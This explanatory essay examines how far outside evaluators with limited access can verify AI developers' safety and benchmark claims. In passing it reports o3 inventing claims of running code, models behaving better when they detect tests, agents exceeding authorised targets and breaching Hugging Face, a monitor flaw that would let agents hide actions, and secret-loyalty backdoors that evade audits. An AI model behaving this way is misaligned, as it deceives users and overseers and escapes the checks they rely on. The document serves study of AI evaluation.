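# Can outside evaluators without deep model access meaningfully check AI developers?

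## What outside evaluators are given, and the case that it is too little

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before releasing them, and some also let outsiders run tests. An outside evaluator is a person or organisation, not part of the developer, that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. Without outside evaluators, nearly all the evidence that a model is safe would come from the company selling it. But they see less of the model than the company's own staff do, have far less computing power, and often have only days to work. People in the field disagree about how much checks under these conditions are worth, and some of the sharpest doubts come from the evaluators themselves.

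SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a fair example of how outside evaluators usually work with developers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, tested the model before OpenAI released it to a limited set of organisations on June 26, 2026. No law required OpenAI to allow this. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI supplied several checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions. It also supplied a "railfree" variant without the model's trained refusals. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, and SecureBio chose its own methods.

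SecureBio tested the model on four sets of expert biology questions and three multi-step tasks with software tools, and its scientists questioned the railfree variant by hand. The model outscored every human expert on all four question sets. The railfree variant reliably found a way to get genetic sequences past a commercial algorithm that screens DNA orders, though the method was already known and awkward to use in practice. After the limited release, SecureBio also tested the safeguards and found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers on that test refuse more than 90%.

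SecureBio published a summary and a full report under its own name. Under its standing terms, developers can see a report before publication and mark confidential business information for removal, but they cannot cut a finding because it is unfavourable.

### Four kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, drew the distinctions on which later work builds.

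With **black-box access**, a tester can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. That is enough to run question sets, write jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), or try attacks developed on a different, openly available model. The access SecureBio describes for GPT-5.6 Sol was a generous form of black-box access. Removing the filters and refusals let SecureBio's staff see answers that ordinary users would not get, but they still had only the model's answers to work from.

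**Grey-box access** adds some information from inside the model. A common example is the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token, the word or piece of a word that it produces at each step. When a model refuses a dangerous request, a tester cannot tell from the refusal alone how close the model came to complying. The probabilities help the tester judge this, and they can also guide an automated search for a prompt that makes the model comply.

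**White-box access** gives a tester access to the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the values it computes while handling an input) and its gradients (which indicate how small changes would alter the result). The tester can use gradients to calculate an attack instead of guessing at one. They can also train the model further to see whether a dangerous ability the developer tried to remove comes back.

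Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to pander to its user. Say the worry is that a model answers differently once a user has mentioned being conservative or liberal. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for pandering, and a thousand conversations without it leave open the thousand-and-first. A white-box tester can train a classifier to read the user's politics off the model's activations. If the classifier cannot do it, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics at all, which is much stronger evidence that it won't pander to them. (If the classifier succeeds, the tester has learned less, since a model may register a user's politics and ignore them.)

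**Outside-the-box access** covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code, documents and the developer's own test results. It is separate from the other three kinds of access, because someone with a complete copy of the weights still can't see which data the developer filtered out or which tests the internal team skipped. A tester who knows what the internal team has already tried can use a short visit to try something else.

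Developers have a reason to limit access, since weights and training methods are valuable and a leak could help a competitor or a criminal. Casper and colleagues propose a partial solution they call "de facto" white-box access, in which evaluators run their analyses on the developer's servers and the weights stay there.

### Adding information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three access levels that combine what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how long they have. The levels include time because a tester with deep access for two days may learn less than one with shallow access for two months.

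| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several checkpoints and to a version without refusals; reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer); filters on or off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, safety measures, assertions about internal test results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
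| AL2 | Adds token probabilities, control over sampling, filter responses, and further training on the tester's own data | Adds run-time settings and a detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full activations and gradients, training towards an objective the tester specifies, and the filters themselves | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

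The two classifications differ on training with the tester's own data, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box access and Casper and colleagues count as white-box. Charnock and colleagues think their levels correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the source of the 20-business-day figure. They think the leading companies could clearly provide AL2 now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

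Practice looks worst in the time column, even at the lowest level. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol, from April 2 to April 9, 2026. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, SecureBio agreed to five business days and received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A test can therefore come close to AL1 on access to the model but get only a fifth of the time that AL1 calls for.

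### Who the evaluators are and what they check

Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field of outside evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive or covertly work against their developers. Transluce, a research nonprofit, studies model behaviour and how well other people's tests measure it. Epoch AI runs benchmarks of general ability, and SecureBio covers biology.

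Government testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have sometimes received more than private groups usually do. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave both bodies several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. Private and public testing also overlap. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that won a three-year contract to help the European Commission monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI.

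How much access these organisations need depends heavily on the sort of claim they are checking. Some claims concern what a model can do, such as whether it can design a sequence that evades DNA screening. Testers can learn a lot about such capabilities through queries alone, provided the developer removes the model's refusals. Outside testers can also check whether safeguards work, at least the ones users encounter.

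Claims about how a model tends to behave are harder to check. Apollo Research has agreed to assess four such claims at OpenAI, which thezvi lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Evaluators could not settle that by querying the model, because the evidence is in the company's own records.

The last claim is that a whole argument about risk holds together. Anthropic publishes risk reports that set out its evidence on how dangerous its models are, and SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. That work requires documents and people who can judge them more than it requires time with the model.

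### From hardly any testing to too little

In 2024 critics made the simpler complaint that the laboratories hardly used outside evaluators. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but the critics could find very little similar testing in the year that followed. Casper and colleagues similarly reported in January 2024 that developers did most evaluation of unreleased models in-house, and that the outsiders they did invite had black-box access plus, at best, limited documentation.

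That complaint is now out of date. By January 2026, Charnock and colleagues treated black-box testing before release as accepted practice among leading developers. In October, Anthropic went much further and gave six METR employees roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's researchers are to analyse models during training, so white-box work by outsiders on closed models may no longer be hypothetical.

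These embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the developer, are still rare. Most third-party assessment relies on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The word "embedded" can also suggest more access than the evaluators have. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, that OpenAI's assessors have "very narrow scopes to their access" and cannot see the company's internal messages.

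### The objection

The current complaint is that outside evaluators do test AI models but are given too little to work with. This complaint combines three separate shortfalls, each with a different remedy.

The most common objection is that evaluators have too little access. A black-box tester can show that a failure exists by producing it, but there are so many possible inputs that no finite set of queries can rule a failure out without further assumptions. This matters because developers want to claim at release that their model has no serious failures.

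Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of the final checkpoint come too late for some of the worst risks, which arise while the company is still training the model or using it internally. It gives the example of OpenAI's agents, which breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing in July 2026.

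Outside evaluators are also short of time. Charnock and colleagues think that with one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no chance to design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. The developer's own team starts far ahead because it already has the code and settings for training the model further, which Casper and colleagues point out can take weeks or months to get right.

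The third shortfall is computing power. Testers quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* say they share one connection to the model with other evaluators and quickly reach a cap on usage. Even a tester who had a month could not run a large evaluation that way.

All three stem from evaluators' dependence on the developer's goodwill. The company decides whether to invite evaluators and which ones. Before Astra's release, OpenAI promised tests by "select AI safety organizations", presumably chosen by OpenAI. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary "you have to stay on their good side", and he attributes the short windows and limited connections to this. METR has disclosed that its work with companies' unreleased models and its free use of their products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

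Together, these points make a strong argument. The developer's staff have had the whole model for months and have reported no serious problem. An outside evaluator with a small part of the same resources, and an incentive to please the developer in order to be invited back, then reports no serious problem either. Someone who was not reassured by the first report seems to have little reason to be reassured by the second.

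### Weaker is not the same as worthless

Defenders of outside evaluation reply that limited checks still catch errors, and that evaluators can negotiate for better access or legislatures can require it. They also argue that even a weak check discourages developers from claiming more about a model's safety or ability than the evidence supports, because a developer that expects outside tests knows it could be contradicted in public.

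The objection makes a good case that an outside evaluator's check is weaker than the internal team's. It does not show that the check is worth little or nothing, though people who press the objection often conclude this. Nobody proposes replacing the developer's tests with the outsider's, so the relevant comparison is between the developer's tests alone and the developer's tests plus the outsider's.

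Suppose, for illustration, that the developer's tests have an 80% chance of finding a flaw that is present, and the outsider's tests have only a 30% chance. The developer alone would miss the flaw 20% of the time. If the two checks miss flaws independently of each other, both would miss it 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of the time, so adding the much weaker check removes nearly a third of the misses. An outsider who only reruns some of the developer's tests adds nothing, and the figure stays at 20%.

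The overlap between the two checks is therefore what matters. Specialists such as SecureBio's virologists may well test things that a general AI company does not. Telling outsiders what the internal team has already tested should also reduce the overlap, and it burdens the developer much less than opening up the weights.

Real cases partly support this. SecureBio found with queries alone that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards let through about a third of high-risk prompts. OpenAI may already have known this, but readers could now learn it from SecureBio's report. In a pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher for three weeks. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the pair found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that agents could have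 used to hide hundreds of actions from it. The researchers had deep access, so the pilot is little evidence about black-box testing, but it shows that two people can find in three weeks something that a large company had missed.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more generally that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, because such access yields concrete evidence about the actual system instead of a description of it. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which has become harder to defend. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about models recognising a test and changing their behaviour to pass it.

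Besides detecting problems, outside evaluators can contribute by publishing what they find, even if the developer already knew it. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result. But not every evaluator has the right to publish. Anthropic's lowest tier of outside evaluators, which currently includes SecureBio, needs the company's approval to publish.

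## What a model's answers alone can prove or disprove

A tester with black-box access can sometimes disprove a developer's claim with one answer. Suppose a developer states that its model never explains how to make a nerve agent. Ten thousand refusals would not prove this, but the statement is false if a tester finds a prompt that gets the explanation and other people get it with the same prompt. That holds even if the tester had a small budget or the model refused every other request.

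Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed at a task, such as breaking into a piece of software. They call the work of getting a model to show the most it can do **elicitation**. A failed test may only mean that the elicitation was poor, for example because the model had the wrong tools or a badly worded request.

Queries are therefore useful for disproving reassuring claims. A single transcript can disprove "the model never does this" or "the model can't do this." Queries are much less useful for disproving boasts. If a developer says its model solved a quarter of a set of hard problems, and an outsider gets it to solve only a tenth, the outsider may have run it in a worse way. Some of the best-known cases in which outsiders corrected an AI developer involve boasts, and they are less clear-cut than they first appear.

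### How much a failed test can hide

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) illustrates how badly a test can underrate a model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out by playing. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that built it, scores models on how few actions they need compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics, yet it scored 7.8%.

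OpenAI's staff looked at the game records and blamed the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC Prize's harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. With these changes, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, against an estimated 48% for the average human tester. OpenAI had an interest in finding a higher score, but ARC Prize later measured a similarly large effect on another model.

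In a puzzle game, only prestige is at stake in this dispute, but the same error would be serious in a test for a dangerous ability. An outsider who tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the harness that didn't retain information, and reported that the model learned poorly from experience, would have falsely reassured readers.

Successes can mislead too if the model has seen the answers before. When OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, the model did very well on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles. OpenAI later said the preview model had been trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

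OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the older vulnerabilities in training, so it built a version of the test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on that version. The newer vulnerabilities may just be harder, so the gap doesn't measure memorisation, but the 39% is better evidence of what the model can work out for itself.

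### The statistics of finding nothing

Most checks for a flaw in a model's behaviour produce a clean result, meaning they don't find the flaw. How much a clean result rules out depends on the number of queries.

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of queries, a tester who sends *n* queries drawn independently at random has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of seeing no failures. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* queries without a failure. The result is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three.

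If 1,000 queries produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. At that rate, 100 million uses of a popular model would produce 300,000 failures. The true number might be zero, but the test can't rule out 300,000. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million queries without a failure.

Failure rates in this range do occur. OpenAI's announcement reports a rate of 0.29% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal circumvention benchmark, which appears to measure how often a model tries to get around an automatic reviewer that has denied it permission. A tester who ran 100 such trials on a model with that rate would have about a 75% chance of seeing no failures. With 1,000 trials, that chance would fall to about 5%.

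The same rule applies to developers. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. Even a small test could show that Astra is much less likely to do this than its predecessor, but it could not show that Astra's true rate is zero. If Astra stayed within its target in all of 100 trials, its true rate could still be 3%, and after 1,000 such trials it could still be 0.3%.

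So a percentage is hard to use without the number of trials. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy looked for details of another of OpenAI's internal tests, which measures hallucination. They complained that Astra's system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) "doesn't even include the number of test items", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

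### Why test queries differ from real use

The rule of three also assumes that the test queries are a random sample of what people will ask the model, which they almost never are.

Testers can miss failures because users do things the testers didn't think to try, such as pasting in strange documents, switching languages halfway through, or carrying on conversations for hours. Some users are also attackers, who search for failures deliberately. A jailbreak that works for one prompt in ten billion would almost certainly not turn up in a random sample of feasible size, but an attacker needs to find it only once and can then post it online.

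The queries are often not independent either. A tester might write 50 scenarios and have software reword each one 20 times, which makes 1,000 queries. If the wording doesn't affect whether the model fails, the tester has effectively run only 50 trials. The bound is then about 6%, twenty times higher than it would be for 1,000 independent queries.

OpenAI warns that its evaluation results may differ slightly from those of the ChatGPT that people use, because it ran the evaluations in a research environment or through its API, with different tools and instructions. The model may also detect that it is being tested, which is why Apollo Research could not rule out, in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than in deployment.

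The mismatch between test tasks and real use can make a model look worse as well as better. For one safety test of Astra, OpenAI deliberately picked computer tasks that tend to provoke misbehaviour, and Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of them. Its rate on ordinary office work is probably much lower, but nobody can calculate that rate from the 2.4% figure without knowing how common such tasks are in real use.

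The answers a model returns may be a biased sample. When ARC Prize ran the released version of o3 at its highest reasoning setting in April 2025, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept that figure off its leaderboard. The answers that came back first were more accurate, and the missing ones tended to be for tasks that weaker models also failed, so 82% would have overstated the model's accuracy.

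For these reasons, 3/*n* is the bound under ideal conditions, and so the least doubt a reader should have after a clean result. The real doubt is usually larger, by an amount that nobody can calculate from the answers alone.

### How far a clean result should move a reader

A clean result is still evidence, and we can calculate its weight with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The calculation also requires how likely the flaw seemed beforehand and the check's detection power, which is the probability that it finds a flaw if one exists.

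Suppose 20 of 100 models have a particular flaw, and an evaluator checks all 100 with a test that detects the flaw 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The test finds the flaw in 6 of the 20 models and misses it in 14. The other 80 models also pass, so 14 of the 94 models with a clean result have the flaw. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a model has the flaw from 20% to about 15%.

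A test that detects the flaw 90% of the time misses only 2 of the 20 flawed models. Of the 82 models that get a clean result, 2 have the flaw, so a clean result lowers the chance that a model is flawed from 20% to about 2%.

Both evaluators would report finding no evidence of the flaw. A reader who doesn't know how likely each evaluator was to detect the flaw if it existed can't tell whether that report is very weak or nearly conclusive evidence that the flaw is absent.

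For the simplest kind of flaw, detection power follows from the number of queries. If a flaw shows up at random in one query in 1,000, it takes about 360 queries to reach a detection power of 30% and about 2,300 to reach 90%. A flaw that appears only after a particular trigger is different. Another thousand queries without the trigger add nothing, and the tester has no way of knowing from the answers that the trigger was missing. (Bigger budgets therefore help with some flaws far more than others.)

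Findings don't have this problem. If a test never raises false alarms, any flaw it reports is real, however low its detection power. The weak evaluator in the example found 6 flawed models where the strong one found 18, but those 6 findings are just as certain. This is the best argument for letting people with modest access run tests, and also why their clean results deserve much less attention than their findings.

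Real tests raise false alarms, for example when a grading program marks a correct answer wrong or a question contains a mistake. Publishing the prompts and the model's answers lets other people find such errors, which matters more than the outside evaluator's reputation.

### A model that described things it had not done

Transluce needed only conversation to find that OpenAI's o3 made false claims about its own actions. Before o3's release in April 2025, Transluce's researchers questioned a version of the model without giving it a tool for running code. It still claimed to have run Python programs to get its results, in one case on a laptop. When challenged, it often defended the claim with more invented detail.

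Here, o3 itself made the specific claim that it had run code. It had no way to run code, so anyone could tell that it had made this up without seeing its weights or training data. Readers could also check the published conversations without trusting Transluce.

The conversations could show that the behaviour existed, but not why. Training might have rewarded confident answers, or the model might have been unable to trace how it had reached its earlier ones, and the transcripts fit both explanations. Conversations that researchers steer towards a weakness also don't show how often ordinary users would run into it.

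OpenAI's models still sometimes misrepresent their own capabilities and the tools they have. In an evaluation OpenAI reported in September 2026, its newest model, Astra, did this about a third as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The model announced and the model released

The other well-known case involving o3 concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with experts. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of them, when most rival models solved about 2%. In Epoch AI's own results, published on April 18, 2025, o3 scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

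Chance is a poor explanation for the 15-point gap. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a score of 10% on the 290 private problems of the main set has a standard error of about two percentage points. If OpenAI used the earlier set of 180 problems, its score had a standard error of a little over three points. The gap would then be about four times the standard error of the difference between the two scores.

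But the gap could have innocent explanations, and Epoch AI lists three. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (another word for a harness), let the model compute for longer on each problem, or run it on a different selection of problems. Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's runs, so it could only guess.

OpenAI also told ARC Prize that the o3 it released was not the model it had previewed in December. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and products, and it had less computing power for each answer. ARC Prize also saw a drop in scores. On ARC-AGI-1, the preview had scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with much more, while the released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium.

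Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI's announcement had given two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. On that reading, Epoch AI's result agrees quite well with the lower score, and the confusion arose because people remembered the higher one. Glazer added that he and his colleagues were "pretty sure" the public could not get the higher level of performance from the model.

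Epoch AI established that the version of o3 available to the public, run in a documented way, solved about a tenth of the problems. This is useful to customers, who would otherwise have gone on assuming it solved a quarter. It doesn't show that OpenAI made a false statement, because a low score can't disprove a higher one that somebody got with more computing power, just as a failed test can't disprove an ability.

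Epoch AI is not fully independent either. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. OpenAI also has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. In this case the result went against OpenAI, which is some evidence that its money didn't buy a favourable score.

The test itself also had errors, which Epoch AI addressed in 42% of the problems in a major update in June 2026, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Both o3 scores predate the update, so the errors don't obviously favour one side, but they show that an outsider's test can need an audit as much as a developer's claim.

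The same question arose over Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025, and the answer was clearer. On the website LMArena, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer, and the votes produce a public ranking. Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. It came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

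Meta had also released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. People who used that version soon noticed that it lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style of the model on the leaderboard. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, including the prompts, answers and votes. In these, the leaderboard model gave longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena also ranked the downloadable version, which finished below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

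Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that LMArena's rules did not forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. But Meta had not told people that the result was for a different model from the one they could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said that the company had fudged its Llama 4 results, according to TNW.

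The Llama 4 evidence is stronger than the o3 evidence because LMArena could test both versions of Llama 4 with the same procedure. Epoch AI never had the December version of o3, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the gap came from the model and how much from the way OpenAI ran it. LMArena also closed the loophole with a September 2025 policy that restricts the leaderboard to generally available models.

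### One model with two scores

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it wrote that the model "saturates" the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a score of 99.9%. A saturated benchmark has become too easy to separate good models from better ones.

ARC Prize published its own runs the same day. It had used two harnesses to test Astra on its semi-private games, which the public can't play online. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model has to select what to record in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. For Astra, these keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compact long records, the two changes OpenAI had argued for in July.

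ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

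The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Both scores are real. ARC Prize reproduced OpenAI's 99.9%, which proves that Astra can solve these games with its memory features. Whether it "saturates" the benchmark depends on the harness. Astra has almost no room to improve with the Provider Adapter harness, but it has 37 points left to gain with the Standard harness. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

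OpenAI's comparison with other models is harder to defend. Its table lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. A footnote says that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance". A careful reader could have worked out the problem from the footnote, but many didn't, including the journalists at TNW, who admit they repeated the comparison without the caveat.

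In a like-for-like comparison on the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Sol scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own July run with the two settings on, but that run used the public games, so the comparison is rough. Astra is a very large improvement by either comparison, but OpenAI exaggerated its size.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence of its harness. The two settings are documented features that any programmer can use, and they are closer to how the company's products work. A harness that discards a model's reasoning measures something few customers will experience. ARC Prize seems to accept that performance with OpenAI's settings is a separate and legitimate question, since it now reports both results for each model and labels them.

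OpenAI's announcement also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who praises Astra for "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The quotation doesn't mention that the parity result came from the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's own page does, and adds that ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI". Readers who saw only OpenAI's page missed these qualifications.

### Scores that moved, and a claim too vague to test

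Another check on the same launch required no access to the model. Fortune (2026) compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that several figures had changed after publication. The score listed for Fable 5.1, a competing model from Anthropic, started at 87.8%, fell to 78% within three hours, and later rose to 83%. TNW identifies this as the FrontierMath score.

On a small test, a few problems can produce a suspicious-looking ten-point drop for a competitor. The hardest tier of FrontierMath now has 43 problems, two of which are public. The percentages fit a test on the other 41, where 87.8% is 36 correct answers and 78% is 32, a difference of four problems. The margin of error on a score like that is about five points, so a lead of two or three problems in either direction is weak evidence that one model is better.

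Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score had also changed, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% or slightly more in the published version. ARC Prize's table suggests an ordinary explanation. Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, and OpenAI says it reports the best score at any effort level. If that explains the change, both figures are true. But picking the best of six runs pushes scores up, so it is useful to know when a company does it.

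In a reply printed by Fortune, OpenAI said that it always verifies evaluations before publication and that changes between a draft and a final version are normal. That explains changes to the draft, but not the figures that changed after the page went up. Reuel and Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Others were less concerned, including Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch and proposed that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

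OpenAI's broadest claim for Astra was that it is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on the models it ranks, gave Astra 61 points on its Intelligence Index at launch. According to TNW, that score was level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. OpenAI printed nearly the same figures in its own table, well below the claim they conflict with.

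This is evidence against the claim, but the claim is so vague that almost no result could refute it. Astra does lead on other tests, and OpenAI could point to those and argue that no single index measures intelligence. Artificial Analysis itself replaced the index with a harder version the next day.

The claims that outsiders did manage to correct or pin down were specific. OpenAI had named a benchmark and a percentage for o3, Meta had a position on a public ranking, and OpenAI had given an exact score for Astra. In each case an outside organisation had the test and could use the model, or at least the version on sale. Transluce's researchers had to choose their own questions, but o3's answers contained specific claims that anyone who knew which tools it had could see were false.

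Many safety claims are imprecise and come without a test that outsiders can run. For example, OpenAI's table for Astra includes internal benchmarks for safe computer use, circumvention and hallucination. Even with unlimited queries, an outsider couldn't check the 0.00% for circumvention without OpenAI's tasks and grading rules. They could at most write a similar test and see whether Astra fails it.

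These cases also don't give a detection rate, because they include only the misleading claims that came to light. Nobody knows how many others went unchallenged over the same period because no outsider had a suitable test. The cases prove that people with ordinary access can catch a large developer making a misleading claim, which some critics doubt, but not that they catch most such claims.

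## What access to a model's internals adds

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes several models that researchers trained to show a secret loyalty only under a particular condition. Black-box audits missed the loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom the models served. The main argument for white-box access is that such a flaw must still be somewhere in the numbers that make up the model, so a tester who can read or change those numbers might find it without guessing the condition.

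Experiments since 2025 only partly support this argument. Access to internals clearly helped with a few kinds of question, such as whether a model is holding back an ability. On other questions, testers skilled at prompting did as well or better.

### Reading, steering and retraining a model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes several thousand numbers for every token, called activations. A **probe** is a small classifier that uses the activations to estimate whether some property is present, such as whether the model's answer is a lie.

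Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe to find out whether six openly available models distinguish tests from ordinary use. They started with 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They took the activations *a* at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences:

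*v* = (1/16) × Σ [*a*(user prompt) − *a*(evaluator prompt)]

The vector *v* points from "test" towards "real use" in the space of activations. To score a new prompt, they scaled *v* to length one, multiplied each of its numbers by the matching number in the prompt's activations, and added up the results. The higher the score, the more the activations resemble those for a real user rather than an evaluator.

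Probes suit questions about what a model registers while it answers, for example whether it treats a statement as false.

**Steering** can show whether that information affects the model's behaviour. The tester adds a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model is writing and checks whether its behaviour changes. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" side, at least three of the models wrote more often that the conversation looked like a test. Pushing the other way lets a tester examine how a model would behave if it mistook a test for real work.

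**Further training** can help testers find hidden abilities. They train the model on a few correct answers and then retest it. A large jump in its chemistry score after one example suggests that the model could already do the tasks, since one worked answer can't teach it much chemistry. Training may also expose behaviours that nobody knew to look for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples brought out hidden behaviours without the input that normally triggers them. Nobody has yet compared that method with other ways of auditing.

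### Games with planted flaws

To measure whether these methods help, researchers need models with known flaws. In an **auditing game**, one team plants a flaw in a model, and other teams with set levels of access try to find it.

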